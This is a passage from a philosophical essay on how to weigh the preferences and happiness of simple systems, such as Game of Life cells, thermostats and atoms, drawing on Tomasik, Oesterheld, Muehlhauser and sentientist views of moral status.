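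Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, describes the same problem for people. If we count every physical system, a person's body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of the forehead is another individual. Counting only the smallest systems would leave out any larger mind they formed together, and counting only the largest would leave out the people inside it. Tomasik finds it more promising to describe each kind of experience as a template and count only the smallest systems that match, which removes the extra air, though someone would still have to choose the templates. For now he uses judgement to pick out the most obvious individuals at each level, which in Life would presumably mean counting an eater but not an eater plus one dead cell.

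On an infinite grid, the total may grow without limit or depend on the order in which we add the terms. Oesterheld proposes subtracting one history's terms from another's and then adding the differences, which lets us compare some histories whose totals are infinite, though others may remain incomparable.

### From preferences to happiness

A preference can be satisfied without its owner finding out. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), changes the formula to measure how far an agent believes that its preferences are satisfied:

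H(*a*@*i*) = Σᵤ P(*u* | *a*@*i*) × E[*u*(*h*) | *a*]

The agent *a* is again a structure. The last term is the utility we would expect if we knew only that the history contained *a*. Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal is to protect the environment. She has read books, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her brain carries traces of all this. If these traces suggest that the environment is in a bad state, Anna counts as unhappy, whatever its real state.

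This is a version of *attitudinal hedonism*, which explains happiness by a person's attitudes instead of by a special feeling. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), most philosophers of wellbeing prefer attitudinal theories of sensory pleasure to theories based on how pleasure feels.

The new formula assumes that an agent knows everything its physical state implies. In our first example, every history under rule 254 that contains the black cell ends with the ring all black. The three cells therefore count as certain of getting what they probably want, and their happiness is 8/15, the same as their welfare. Oesterheld admits that the formula does not capture what an agent really knows, and suggests looking at the algorithm the agent runs instead. But it is also hard to decide which algorithm a physical system runs.

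People can also draw the wrong conclusions from what they know. Oesterheld imagines Bob, who puts his chance of dying in a car crash next year at 0.0001 per cent when his information implies 0.01 per cent. Bob is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs the same weight as new ones, although winning the lottery usually makes people much happier at first than it does years later.

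### How much does a thermostat matter?

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives a thermostat's preference an extremely small weight. He would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He keeps the weight above zero because animals resemble very complicated thermostats, in that they sense their surroundings and act to keep their bodies in a suitable state. We could require a minimum complexity before a preference counts, but he sees no natural place to set it.

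In *Do video game characters matter morally*, Tomasik accepts that even a falling stone has desires to some degree, a conclusion Searle considered absurd. He regards goals as a way of describing mechanical systems, which fits some systems better than others. He therefore relies on as-if goals and denies that intrinsic goals are a separate kind.

Tiny moral weights can add up to a large total. *Is there suffering in fundamental physics* compares roughly 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe with 10¹⁰ humans. If each atom has more than 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, the atoms matter more in total. The same comparison applies to the chess player in Life, which has about 10¹³ cells by Dennett's estimate. The player matters more than all its cells combined only if each cell counts for less than a ten-trillionth as much as the player.

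Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, disputed this in *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*. He thought that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all. He compared consciousness to furniture, a concept with fuzzy edges that still doesn't apply to an electron even slightly. He also thought that caring about one thing doesn't give someone a reason to care a little about very different things, just as loving brutalist architecture in Ukraine is no reason to be a little fond of sea slugs.

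Tomasik replied that ignoring tiny degrees is fine in ordinary conversation, but that anyone trying to maximise a total has to decide whether 10⁸⁰ of them add up to something. I think this explains why it matters whether the moral weight is tiny or zero, but it doesn't show that the weight is tiny. Tomasik finds it unappealing that physics might outweigh everything else, and gives some weight to other moral views.

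Muehlhauser also wouldn't care about a giant lookup table that reproduced a brain's behaviour. His moral concern therefore depends on something intrinsic to the system, which an as-if goal can't establish. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding points out that suffering in animals depends on specific genes and neural structures, so we shouldn't expect it in simple systems that have nothing remotely like them. By that standard, a thermostat or a cell under rule 254 is unlikely to suffer.

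### Preferences without feeling

A more complex system might have preferences and still feel nothing. *Sentientists* hold that such preferences carry no moral weight of their own because, in van der Deijl's formulation, a being without sentience has no moral status. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd distinguishes people who think moral status requires pleasant or unpleasant experience from those who think any consciousness is enough. The second group could grant moral status to "Vulcans", imaginary beings who are conscious but have no emotions. Both groups require an intrinsic goal, rather than an as-if one, whose owner has something at stake. They think only a conscious being can have anything at stake in the morally relevant sense.

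A friend told Tomasik that something without feelings seems no more valuable than a rock. Tomasik answered with the Golden Rule. He cares most about reducing suffering, and he wants other people to help him do it even though he would be happier if they erased that concern and filled him with drugs. He concludes that he should likewise respect what other agents care about, even if it has nothing to do with their feelings. He also argues that reading a friend's private diary violates her preference even if she never finds out.

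These examples show that a preference can matter even when nobody feels its frustration. But Tomasik and the diary's owner are both sentient, and a sentientist can say that is why their preferences count. The argument applies to the chess player in Life only if we also assume that things can matter to an agent that feels nothing.

Some philosophers accept that assumption or look for another basis for moral concern. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. Autonomy requires more than behaving as if one had a goal, so a cell that looks up its next colour in a table would presumably not qualify. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that if a thin kind of desire without consciousness is enough, some existing AI systems may have moral standing.

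Anyone who gives moral weight to as-if goals also has to decide whether a system is getting what it wants. As we saw, we can describe a rule 30 cell either as always getting the colour it wants or as never getting it. Oesterheld's formula excludes the second description by assuming that the chooser is roughly rational. But in *Do video game characters matter morally*, Tomasik doubts that a desire matters less because its owner is bad at fulfilling it. His example is someone who longs to discover the final theory of physics but can't understand first-grade maths. If he is right, the same grid could be full of satisfied cells or frustrated ones, and we couldn't tell which from their behaviour. Sentientists don't face this problem with rule 30 unless they think its cells can feel.
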